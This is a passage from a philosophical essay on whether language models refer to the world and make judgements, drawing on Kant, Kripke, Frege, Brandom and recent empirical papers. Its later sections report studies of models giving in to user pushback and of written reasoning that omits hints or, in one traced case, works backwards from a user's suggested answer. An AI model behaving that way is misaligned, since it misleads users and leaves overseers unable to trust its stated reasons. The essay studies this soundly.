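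A second problem is that roles may not determine when a sentence is true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that an electronic AND-gate has the same structure as the rules for "and", but it may have nothing to do with truth:

| Input A | Input B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Nothing in the table shows whether the gate computes "and" or "or". It computes "and" if 1 stands for "true", and "or" if 0 does, because the output is then true whenever at least one input is.

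Block's version was broader, because his roles ran from the senses, through reasoning, to action. For example, a person who believes that it is raining and that the umbrella is upstairs goes upstairs to get it. A model trained and used only on text lacks the links to the senses and to action. It is also unclear whether such a model makes inferences in the sense Block's theory requires or only reproduces their pattern. Robert Brandom's account of inference as commitment would require still more.

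### A function from post-training

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, consider a model's internal states as well as its outputs. They hold that a state is about whales only if it carries information about whales and has the function of doing so. The information comes from the people who wrote the training text, since whales influenced what they wrote. The function is harder for a state to acquire, because pretraining selects states for predicting text.

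Post-training can connect a model's internal states to facts about the world. Suppose raters prefer "A whale is a mammal" to "A whale is a fish" because whales are mammals. Training then strengthens or keeps the states that produced the correct answer, and it does so because of a fact about whales. Coelho Mollo and Millière think pretraining alone can have the same effect in limited domains. Othello is a plausible example because predicting legal moves depends directly on the state of the board.

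Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, doubts that post-training matters this much, because it doesn't greatly change a model's internal representations and early GPT models had similar abilities without it. But an internal state can gain a function without changing, if training keeps it for a new reason.

Søgaard raises a more fundamental objection. Suppose a pretrained model already gives the preferred answers, so post-training changes none of its parameters. The models before and after post-training are then identical, but on this view only the post-trained one has states about whales. Defenders can accept this, as they would for hearts: an exact copy of a heart, formed by accident, wouldn't have the function of pumping blood in the historical sense of "function". But then content no longer helps to explain what a model does, since both models behave identically.

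Raters can share popular misconceptions, so the case is stronger when the reward depends on something other than opinion, such as whether a computer program runs.

### Do models converge on one structure?

The replies based on chains of use and on functions both appeal to something beyond structure. A more ambitious reply is that the structure of language is rich enough by itself to pick out the world. In support, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks trained on different data are converging on one representation of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In this analogy, pictures and texts are shadows cast by the same world.

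For their main measure, they give pictures to a vision model and the pictures' captions to a language model. For each picture, they find its 10 nearest neighbours in the vision model and its caption's 10 nearest neighbours in the language model. If three of the neighbouring pictures have their captions among the neighbouring captions, the score is 0.3. They average this score over all the pictures.

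"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" found that the better a language model was at predicting text, the more its nearest neighbours for each caption matched a vision model's nearest neighbours for the paired picture. Among 78 vision models, the more capable ones were also more alike. The paper suggests that fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, so training on more tasks leaves models less room to differ. The language–vision scores were still low, at most about 0.16 out of 1. Chance would give about 0.01, since the test compared ten neighbours out of a possible 1,023.

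*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) tested whether larger models look more alike because of how researchers measure similarity. Some similarity measures rise automatically when vectors have more dimensions. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers, and larger models have more layers. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions among the pictures and calculated a threshold that scores from the mismatched pairs rarely exceed. They then subtracted this threshold from the raw score and divided the result by the gap between the threshold and a perfect score of 1, as in Garg's correction for probes. Raw scores below the threshold became zero. With a threshold of 0.3, a raw score of 0.4 becomes about 0.14.

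They applied this to 204 pairs of models. The correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a standard measure that compares all the similarities at once, but stayed near 0.85 for the neighbour measure. They concluded that models are becoming more alike in which things are neighbours, but not in how far apart things are. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis, after Plato's student.

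In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) think the question about distances is still open. For the LLaMA-1 models, they found that correcting the best match between layers changed the trend with language-model size from 0.68 to −0.85. The trend kept its sign when they instead compared fixed layers, either halfway up or at the top.

The neighbour result is also in dispute. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that the agreement collapses on larger sets of examples. Shi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the test becoming stricter. The 10 nearest of 100,000 pictures are much closer together than the 10 nearest of 1,000, so matching them requires agreement about finer details. When they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the set, the agreement stayed nearly stable in several of their tests.

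### Translation without paired examples

If two models arrange texts in a similar way, we should be able to match their vectors without knowing which texts the vectors represent. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, built a program that does this. They gave it one text encoder's vectors for a million passages and another encoder's vectors for a million different passages, with no passage in both sets.

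The program learns to translate vectors from one space to the other under three main constraints. Translated vectors must be hard to distinguish from real ones, they must return to their starting point when translated back, and the dot products between texts must survive. The table shows how often the translated vector was closest to the correct one:

| Translation | Text like the training data | Tweets | Medical records |
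|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 99% | 99% | 60% |
| Granite to GTE | 95% | 95% | 8% |
| GTR to E5 | 84% | 53% | 1% |
| GTE to Stella | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On text like the training data, each vector had 8,192 possible matches, so guessing would almost never succeed. The cosine between Granite's and GTR's vectors for the same text averaged −0.03 before translation and 0.80 after. GTE's and Stella's vectors already matched without translation. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. The results on medical records suggest that the shared structure is less reliable, or at least harder to use, on text unlike the training data.

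This is a partial answer to Harnad. An English speaker with a Chinese–Chinese dictionary and an English–English one might be able to match the two by their structure, and so learn what the Chinese words mean. But the English speaker already knows what the English words stand for. Someone who knew neither language could match the dictionaries and still not know what any of the words stand for. Søgaard says that this kind of alignment gives models "weak" reference, which is reference to another representation of the world rather than to the world itself.

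### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman objected to Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman pointed out that any collection of things can have any structure, provided there are enough of them.

Suppose all we know about four words is that "whale" is near "shark" and "cow" is near "sheep". We can define a relation that holds only between a spoon and the Moon, and between Peru and a violin. These four things then have the same structure as the words, so the structure can't be what makes "whale" refer to whales instead of spoons.

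Even when we know which things a group of words stands for, we may not be able to tell from structure alone which word stands for which thing. A perfect circle of months can be matched to the calendar in 24 ways, because we can start at any of the 12 months and go in either direction. Links to words like "ski" and "beach" rule out most of these matches, but then something has to determine what "ski" stands for.

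Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a similar point about language models. They imagine a community that speaks English*, which has the same sentences as English, used equally often, but with entirely different meanings. A model trained on English* text would learn the same parameters as one trained on English. An externalist can accept this and say the two models' words differ in meaning because of their different histories, but someone who thinks structure alone fixes meaning can't give that answer.

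The usual reply to Newman is that made-up relations shouldn't count. The relation between the spoon and the Moon is only a list of pairs, while distance in kilometres exists whether or not anyone defines it. If the distances between a model's vectors for cities match the distances in kilometres, that is a discovery, because they might not have matched. The same is true of the convergence results and of Jha and colleagues' translations, because each model's training fixed its similarities before anyone compared them.

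So Newman's objection doesn't make the similarities between models trivial, but it does show that something besides structure must make the vectors represent distance in kilometres rather than some other relation. One candidate is the system's own use of the correspondence, as with Othello-GPT's board. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that convergence may be mere correlation without a criterion for what fixes content. Structure can do much to determine what a model's states represent, but only in combination with their causes or their use.

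### What images, tools and action add

Many current models process pictures and use software tools, and some control robots. Whether this helps depends on the theory:

| What gives words meaning | Images | Tools and action |
|---|---|---|
| More than any program can provide (Searle) | no help, since a camera only delivers more symbols | no help |
| Basic words tied to the senses (Harnad) | essential, or some other sense | helpful for words about doing things |
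| Speakers' intentions (Hattiangadi and Schoubye) | no help on their own | perhaps evidence of intentions |
| A chain of use (Mandelkern and Linzen) | unnecessary | unnecessary |
| A role from senses to action (Block) | supply the inputs | supply the outputs |
| A function of tracking the world (Coelho Mollo and Millière) | help only if training selects for tracking | help only if training selects for tracking |

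Bender and Koller's argument covers only systems trained on form alone, so it doesn't apply to a model that also learns from photographs of whales. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that neither training on images nor having a body is necessary or sufficient for reference. They argue that a model could train on captioned pictures and still have only the function of predicting captions.

On their account, tools can make a difference when the result of an action decides the reward. Suppose a model learns to manage files on a computer, and training rewards it only if the right file ends up in the right folder. A state that tracks whether the file exists will help the model succeed, and training will strengthen that state because of what is on the disk, regardless of what people have written about such files. If someone deletes the file without telling the model, the state will be wrong, and the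 next command that uses the file will fail.

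## What judgement adds to classification

A system may produce words that refer to things without judging anything. Robert Brandom, in *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, gives the example of a parrot trained to say "That's red" when it sees red things. The parrot may be as accurate as any person. It also classifies things in a sense, because it responds to red things in one way and to everything else in another. But iron classifies things in the same sense, since it rusts in some surroundings and not in others, and nobody thinks that iron makes judgements about its surroundings.

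Brandom points out that saying the parrot lacks awareness names the difference without explaining it. Philosophers since Kant have described more precisely what is missing, though they disagree about how much a judgement requires.

### Bringing a case under a rule

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant describes judgement as the ability to tell whether something falls under a rule. A New York jury had to do this in 1818. State law required an inspector to check fish oil for a fee, and a merchant refused to pay it for whale oil, arguing that whales aren't fish. The jury heard from whalers and a leading naturalist, and decided for the inspector.

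Kant argues that rules alone can never settle such cases. Suppose the law had defined a fish as any animal that lives in water and has fins. The jury would then have had to decide whether a whale's flipper is a fin. A definition of "fin" would have raised the same problem, because somebody has to apply that rule too. Kant concludes that judgement is a talent that people can practise but nobody can teach. A doctor or a judge may know every rule of the profession and still misapply them, much as GPT-4o could define a rhyme scheme and then choose a word that didn't rhyme.

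Kant thinks examples sharpen judgement. He also warns that they seldom fit a rule exactly, and that they can get people used to treating rules as formulas rather than principles. Language models learn almost entirely from examples, so in this respect they are closer to Kant's picture of judgement than older programs with hand-written rules. The models that subtracted the five small kiwis illustrate his warning.

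Kant later distinguished determining judgement, which applies a known rule to a case, from reflecting judgement, which starts from a case and looks for a rule. The jury's verdict was a determining judgement. Zoologists needed reflecting judgement when they first examined a platypus, which has fur and lays eggs. Cambi's *Outsourcing Judgement* uses this distinction to ask whether courts could hand legal judgement over to language models. A classifier with a fixed list of categories can't make reflecting judgements, but language models have no such list. ARC-AGI-3 tests something like reflecting judgement by requiring players to work out the rules of unfamiliar games.

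Kant also held that judging is more than associating. People who often lift things may come to expect a feeling of weight, but someone who judges that a body is heavy claims that the body itself has weight, whoever lifts it. Similarly, a person who judges that whales are mammals makes a claim about whales, which could be false however often "whale" and "mammal" appear together in text.

### Whether similarity ends the regress

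Measuring nearness seems to avoid Kant's regress, because it needs no further rule. A program can assign each animal to the category with the nearest prototype by calculating the distances and choosing the shortest, without anyone having to interpret anything.

But someone has to choose how to measure nearness. In the earlier example, the whale was classified as a fish or a mammal depending on whether the method used averages or remembered animals, and on how quickly similarity fell with distance. Each of these procedures can be applied without further instructions, so nearness ends the regress of instructions, but it doesn't provide a standard for deciding which procedure is right.

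Kant describes the concept of a dog as a rule for picturing a four-footed animal in general, which no single picture could replace. A prototype alone would not fit this description. It is a single point, so it can sort dogs from other animals only when combined with a measure of similarity and a boundary.

Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein shows why it is hard to find a standard of correctness in someone's past behaviour. Suppose a person has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Their answers fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. The past answers therefore don't determine whether the correct answer to 68 + 57 is 125 or 5.

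Kripke rejects the natural reply that this person was always disposed to answer 125. He objects that people's dispositions determine what they would say, not what they should say according to a rule. For example, some people are disposed to forget to carry the 1. If their dispositions fixed the rule, they would be correctly following some strange rule, and their answers would not be mistakes in addition.

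Early in training, the small network that learned addition modulo 113 got its training sums right and most new sums wrong. We could say it was adding badly, or that it was correctly computing some other function that agrees with addition on the training sums. Both descriptions fit every output. Later it used one general method, the rotation of angles, which makes the second description look contrived. But Kripke's question also applies to mechanisms, because a mechanism can malfunction, and what counts as a malfunction depends on what it is supposed to compute. Training might supply that standard by giving the network's states a purpose, though training covered only a finite list of sums. If the standard comes instead from the researchers, who knew which function they wanted, it is their standard rather than the network's.

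### Accepting a thought as true

In notes collected as *Some Frege Passages from Late Fragments on Logic*, Gottlob Frege distinguishes grasping a thought, recognising it as true, and telling others that it is true. Only recognising it as true is a judgement. A person who wonders whether whales are fish, or who says "If whales are fish, they have gills", grasps the thought that whales are fish without accepting it.

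A language model that plays a sailor from 1700 may write "The whale is a fish" and give "fish" a probability of 95%. The sentence and its probability are therefore not enough for a judgement in Frege's sense. The model would also need some internal difference between entertaining a thought and accepting it as true. Truth probes are the best evidence so far that models have this difference, but researchers have mostly tested how it affects the way models label statements.

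### Taking on a commitment

Brandom's own account comes from Wilfrid Sellars. A person who says "That's red" has the same reliable disposition as the parrot but, unlike the parrot, also treats the claim as ruling out "That's green", as following from "That's scarlet" and as implying "That's coloured". Nobody can therefore have just one concept, since having a concept consists partly in linking it to others.

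Besides these links, Brandom's account in *The Centrality of Sellars’ Two-Ply Account of Observation* requires the speaker to endorse the claim. He illustrates this with Sellars's story of a tie shop. John can tell green ties from blue ones in daylight, but after he installs electric lights, he finds that he keeps calling blue ties green. He learns to say "It looks green" instead, which shows the same disposition to call the tie green but withholds the endorsement. According to Brandom (2018), making a claim means taking on a commitment, and others can always ask what entitles the speaker to it.

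A model trained only on text is nearly the opposite of the parrot. It has many links between claims but no disposition to respond to red things. Brandom, adapting Kant, says that responses without inferences are blind and inferences without responses are empty. So a text-only model might fail Sellars's test because it lacks the responses, while a model that also processes photographs has both responses and inferences in some form.

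The links must also be inferences, not mere habits. Sellars was interested in inferences that depend on the content of the words. In Brandom's example, anyone who knows that Pittsburgh lies west of Princeton can conclude that Princeton lies east of Pittsburgh. Sellars thought that accepting such steps is part of understanding "west" and "east". Radouane and colleagues tested this kind of step on small models and got poor results. Sellars considered and rejected the view that these steps are only associations "concealing their intellectual nudity with stolen 'therefores'". Many sceptics now hold that view of language models.

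### Drawing a conclusion because of its premises

In *What is inference?*, Paul Boghossian (2012) gives an everyday example. You wake up and remember that it rained last night. You know that if it rained, the streets are wet, so you infer that they are wet and choose your shoes accordingly. Someone who thinks of wet streets whenever they think of rain, purely out of habit, would end up with the same belief without inferring it.

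Boghossian explains the difference with his Taking Condition. To infer something, a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that. A good argument invented afterwards doesn't meet this condition, because it didn't produce the belief.

It is unclear what "taking" could be. If it is a further belief that the premises support the conclusion, the thinker has to infer the conclusion from three beliefs instead of two, which seems to require another act of taking, and so on. Lewis Carroll published a version of this puzzle in 1895. In *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, Smithies argues that the condition can't account for all the knowledge people ordinarily gain by inference, and that we can understand inference without it. Millière and Buckner report a related complaint that accounts requiring taking exclude unconscious and animal reasoning.

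In *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, Boghossian (2019) answers the charge of over-intellectualising by pointing out that people do sometimes ask themselves explicitly what follows from a belief. Before the 2016 US election, for example, people wondered whether the evidence showed that Donald Trump would lose. That is a fair description of careful reasoning, but it doesn't show that every inference works this way.

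### The three-premise argument

These accounts suggest a premise that the sceptic's original argument lacked:

1. Vector geometry and probability fix a model's outputs.
2. Judging requires answering to reasons.
3. If geometry and probability fix a system's outputs, the system doesn't answer to reasons.
4. Therefore language models don't judge.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise.

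The first premise is true at one level of description. At another level, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin" because its features for Dallas had activated its features for Texas. The numbers determine the output in both descriptions, but only the second description indicates which facts the output depended on.

The second premise is too strong on some readings. An experienced radiologist may spot a tumour without being able to explain how. Brandom's version allows for this, because a report need not come from an inference as long as other claims can be inferred from it and it is open to challenge. The premise is plausible in that form, but less plausible if it requires every judgement to meet the Taking Condition.

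The third premise has the most serious problem. Electrical and chemical signals determine what a brain does, so if being determined in that way rules out answering to reasons, people don't judge either. Frege wrote that the dance of atoms in his brain was no more true or false than an eddy in a river. He inferred that truth belongs to thoughts and not to brain processes, and he still believed that people make judgements. The sceptic's objection that vectors are only numbers, and so neither true nor false, applies equally to brain cells.

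"Answering to reasons" also has two meanings, and the premise fails on both. It can mean that a system's verdict depends on how good the reasons are. Lean's proof checker does this for one kind of reason. Its code fixes everything it does, yet it accepts a proof only if every step follows. The phrase can also mean that others are entitled to hold the system to its claims and demand a justification. We can't tell whether they are from a description of the mechanism, just as we can't tell from a chemical analysis of a banknote whether shops have to accept it.

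The proof checker responds to reasons but doesn't judge anything, so judgement must require more than responding to reasons. But the sceptic now has to show that models respond badly to reasons, that they lack the right standing among people who give and ask for reasons, or that judgement requires something else that models lack.

### Who holds a model to its word

Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, develops the argument about standing by distinguishing following a rule from merely conforming to it. He argues that language models only conform. Adults who correct a child treat the child as having made a commitment and as responsible for it, whereas developers who train a model adjust its probabilities. Sambrotta concludes that a chatbot's statements, which he calls "degenerate speech acts", only simulate assertions.

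His claim that a model's norms remain statistical even after post-training is doubtful, because it comes close to treating the training objective as a full description of the system. His point about commitment is stronger. A person who withdraws a claim needs a new reason to make it again. But suppose a model answers "mammal" with a probability of 95% and "fish" with 5%. In a thousand separate conversations, about 50 users will get "fish". If one of them persuades the model to withdraw the answer, nothing changes in the other 49 conversations, because the parameters stay the same.

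Within one conversation, the model's input includes its earlier claims, and it can defend or withdraw them. So if there is a commitment, it may belong to the conversation rather than to the model. Products that save notes between conversations extend that commitment a little further.

Other inferentialists are more favourable. One proposal, which Sambrotta rejects, says chatbots make "proto-assertions", like children beginning to learn a language. He also cites Simonelli's *Sapience without sentience* (2026), an inferentialist approach to language models, among proposals that conceptual understanding might exist without conscious awareness. Inferentialism suits that view because it explains concepts by what speakers do with claims, not by what they feel. The two sides disagree mainly about whether producing the right inferences is enough or a speaker must also be accountable for them.

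### Having something at stake

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith called the calculation that computers excel at "reckoning", and reserved "judgment" for deliberate, unbiased thought that rests on ethical commitment and responsible action. Melanie Mitchell, in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, quotes his view that a system must distinguish right from wrong and also "care about the difference". She thinks today's chatbots have no self for which anything is at stake.

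By caring, Smith meant caring about getting things right, not about who wins, so his account can allow for the impartial judges we usually want. But a bored juror who thinks whale oil is obviously fish oil, and votes that way to get home, has still made a judgement, though a careless one. Caring therefore looks more like a condition for judging well than for judging at all. Smith described judgement as a standard human thinking should aspire to, which suggests that much human thinking falls short of it. Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, also finds his conception highly idealised. She accepts that it may be a suitable standard for intelligence, but thinks its implications for when people should use AI are less clear.

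### Good arguments and bare pushback

Experiments can test whether a model's verdict depends on the quality of the reasons it is given. The ideal experiment would challenge the model's answers with good arguments, bad arguments and bare contradictions. If the model changed its answer 80% of the time after a good argument and 20% of the time after a bad argument or a bare contradiction, it would be responding to the quality of the argument. If it changed its answer 60% of the time in every case, it would be responding only to disagreement.

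*SycEval* (2025), by Aaron Fanous and colleagues, comes fairly close to this design. They challenged the answers of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to questions about mathematics and medicine. After the challenge, the answers changed from wrong to right in 43.5% of all cases and from right to wrong in 14.7%, a total of 58.2%. The ratio of corrections to new mistakes, about three to one, depends on how many of the original answers were wrong, so it doesn't measure good judgement.

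The type of challenge is more informative. The models switched to right answers most often after bare contradictions, and to wrong answers most often after challenges that included citations. A citation supporting a wrong answer isn't a good reason to switch, so the models were partly responding to what looked like a reason. People who couldn't check the source might do the same.

In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), Kim and Khashabi found that models were more likely to accept a counterargument when a user raised it in reply to the model's answer than when the model compared both positions side by side. The quality of the argument can't explain that difference. Models were also more likely to give in when the user's counterargument included detailed reasoning, even if that reasoning led to a wrong conclusion.

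This suggests that models can weigh arguments to some extent, but that the pressure to agree interferes. The model in *Leap-Of-Thought* responded to a good reason when it stopped denying that whales have belly buttons after learning that mammals have them. People also give in to social pressure. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people who heard a whole group give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line agreed with it about a third of the time. Many of them didn't believe what they said, so in Frege's terms they asserted something without judging it to be true. Running a truth probe on a model before and after it gives in to pressure could show whether models do something similar.

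The models in *SycEval* date from 2024, so its percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

### Whether the stated reasons did the work

A model that gives a good reason for its answer may have reached the answer in another way. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted option, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

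In most cases the written reasoning left out something that had changed the answer. The method detects only this omission, so the rest of the reasoning may still have affected the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues traced one such case inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and the prompt mentioned that the user had got 4 by hand. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, which gives 4. The trace indicated that it had got 0.8 by working backwards, dividing the user's 4 by 5. With the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.755 and the answer is 3. On an easier problem with the square root of 0.64, the trace showed that the model did calculate the root.

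The cosine example clearly violates the Taking Condition. The model derived the cosine from the suggested answer, then presented it in the written argument as support for that answer. The square root example shows that this doesn't always happen, so checking the condition requires looking inside the model in each case.

People also misreport their reasons. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none mentioned its position as a reason. A system that gives mistaken explanations may therefore still judge, but its explanations are weak evidence of what its judgements were based on, as they are for people.

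### One point of view

For Kant, judgements must also belong together in a single consciousness, which he called the unity of apperception. Vollet (2024), in *Inferential Limits of Machine’s Intelligence*, argues that we can't tell machines from people by comparing only how successful their inferences are. He thinks Kant's theory can distinguish them, because a person who judges consciously grasps how concepts and experience fit together, while a machine only manipulates signs. He concedes that new discoveries about machines or consciousness could overturn this.

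In *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, M. Beatrice Fazi uses Kant to argue that the models combine representations into a unified whole, and that this unity is "that of a structure, not a self". She doesn't claim they understand anything. In her view, they build "a representational world within" and don't refer to the world outside.

Denson (2025), in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, accepts that models combine representations but doubts that they need this kind of unity, or that it makes sense to attribute a separate world to them. Denson's view is the better basis for a theory of judgement, because if "whale" in a model's output referred only to something in a world inside the model, facts about real whales couldn't make it wrong for the model to call a whale a fish.

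Some readers of Kant treat unity as a task, which makes it easier to test. On this reading, whoever makes a judgement has to draw its consequences and give up whatever conflicts with it. A model whose outputs place Prescot both west and east of Todmorden has failed at this task, whether or not it is conscious.

### What the answer "mammal" amounts to

Suppose that a current chatbot, asked what kind of animal a whale is, answers "a mammal".

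| Condition | What would meet it | Does the answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Applying a rule (Kant) | classing unfamiliar animals correctly too | probably |
| A standard of correctness (Kripke) | something that makes "fish" a mistake, and not just unlikely | yes, if training or the practice of users can supply it |
| Acceptance as true (Frege) | an internal difference between answering and playing the sailor | partly, judging by truth probes |
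| Links to other claims (Sellars and Brandom) | also concluding that whales breathe air and aren't fish | mostly, though consistency varies |
| Commitment (Brandom) | defending the answer or withdrawing it for a reason | within one conversation at most |
| Taking premises as support (Boghossian) | the reason given is what produced the answer | unknown without looking inside |
| Caring about being right (Smith) | the difference between right and wrong matters to the system | no good evidence |

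The parrot's "That's red" would fail nearly all of these. Most people's answer that whales are mammals would have trouble with the Taking Condition, because they remember it rather than infer it. Boghossian replies that a person's belief keeps the basis on which they first formed it, even if they have since forgotten it, so someone who learned about whales from a teacher still believes what the teacher said on that basis. It is hard to find anything similar in a model, because pretraining changed its parameters a little at a time over many texts, and there was no obvious point at which the model considered whether whales are mammals and concluded that they are.

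The New York jury's question is a harder test, because knowing that whales are mammals doesn't settle it. A good juror could accept the zoology and still find for the inspector, reasoning that the legislature used "fish" as ordinary people did. The same juror should reconsider on learning that oil merchants never called whale oil "fish oil", but not merely because the merchant's lawyer repeated the claim more loudly. Researchers could present both changes to a model, then intervene on its hidden states to check whether the fact about merchants caused the change in verdict.
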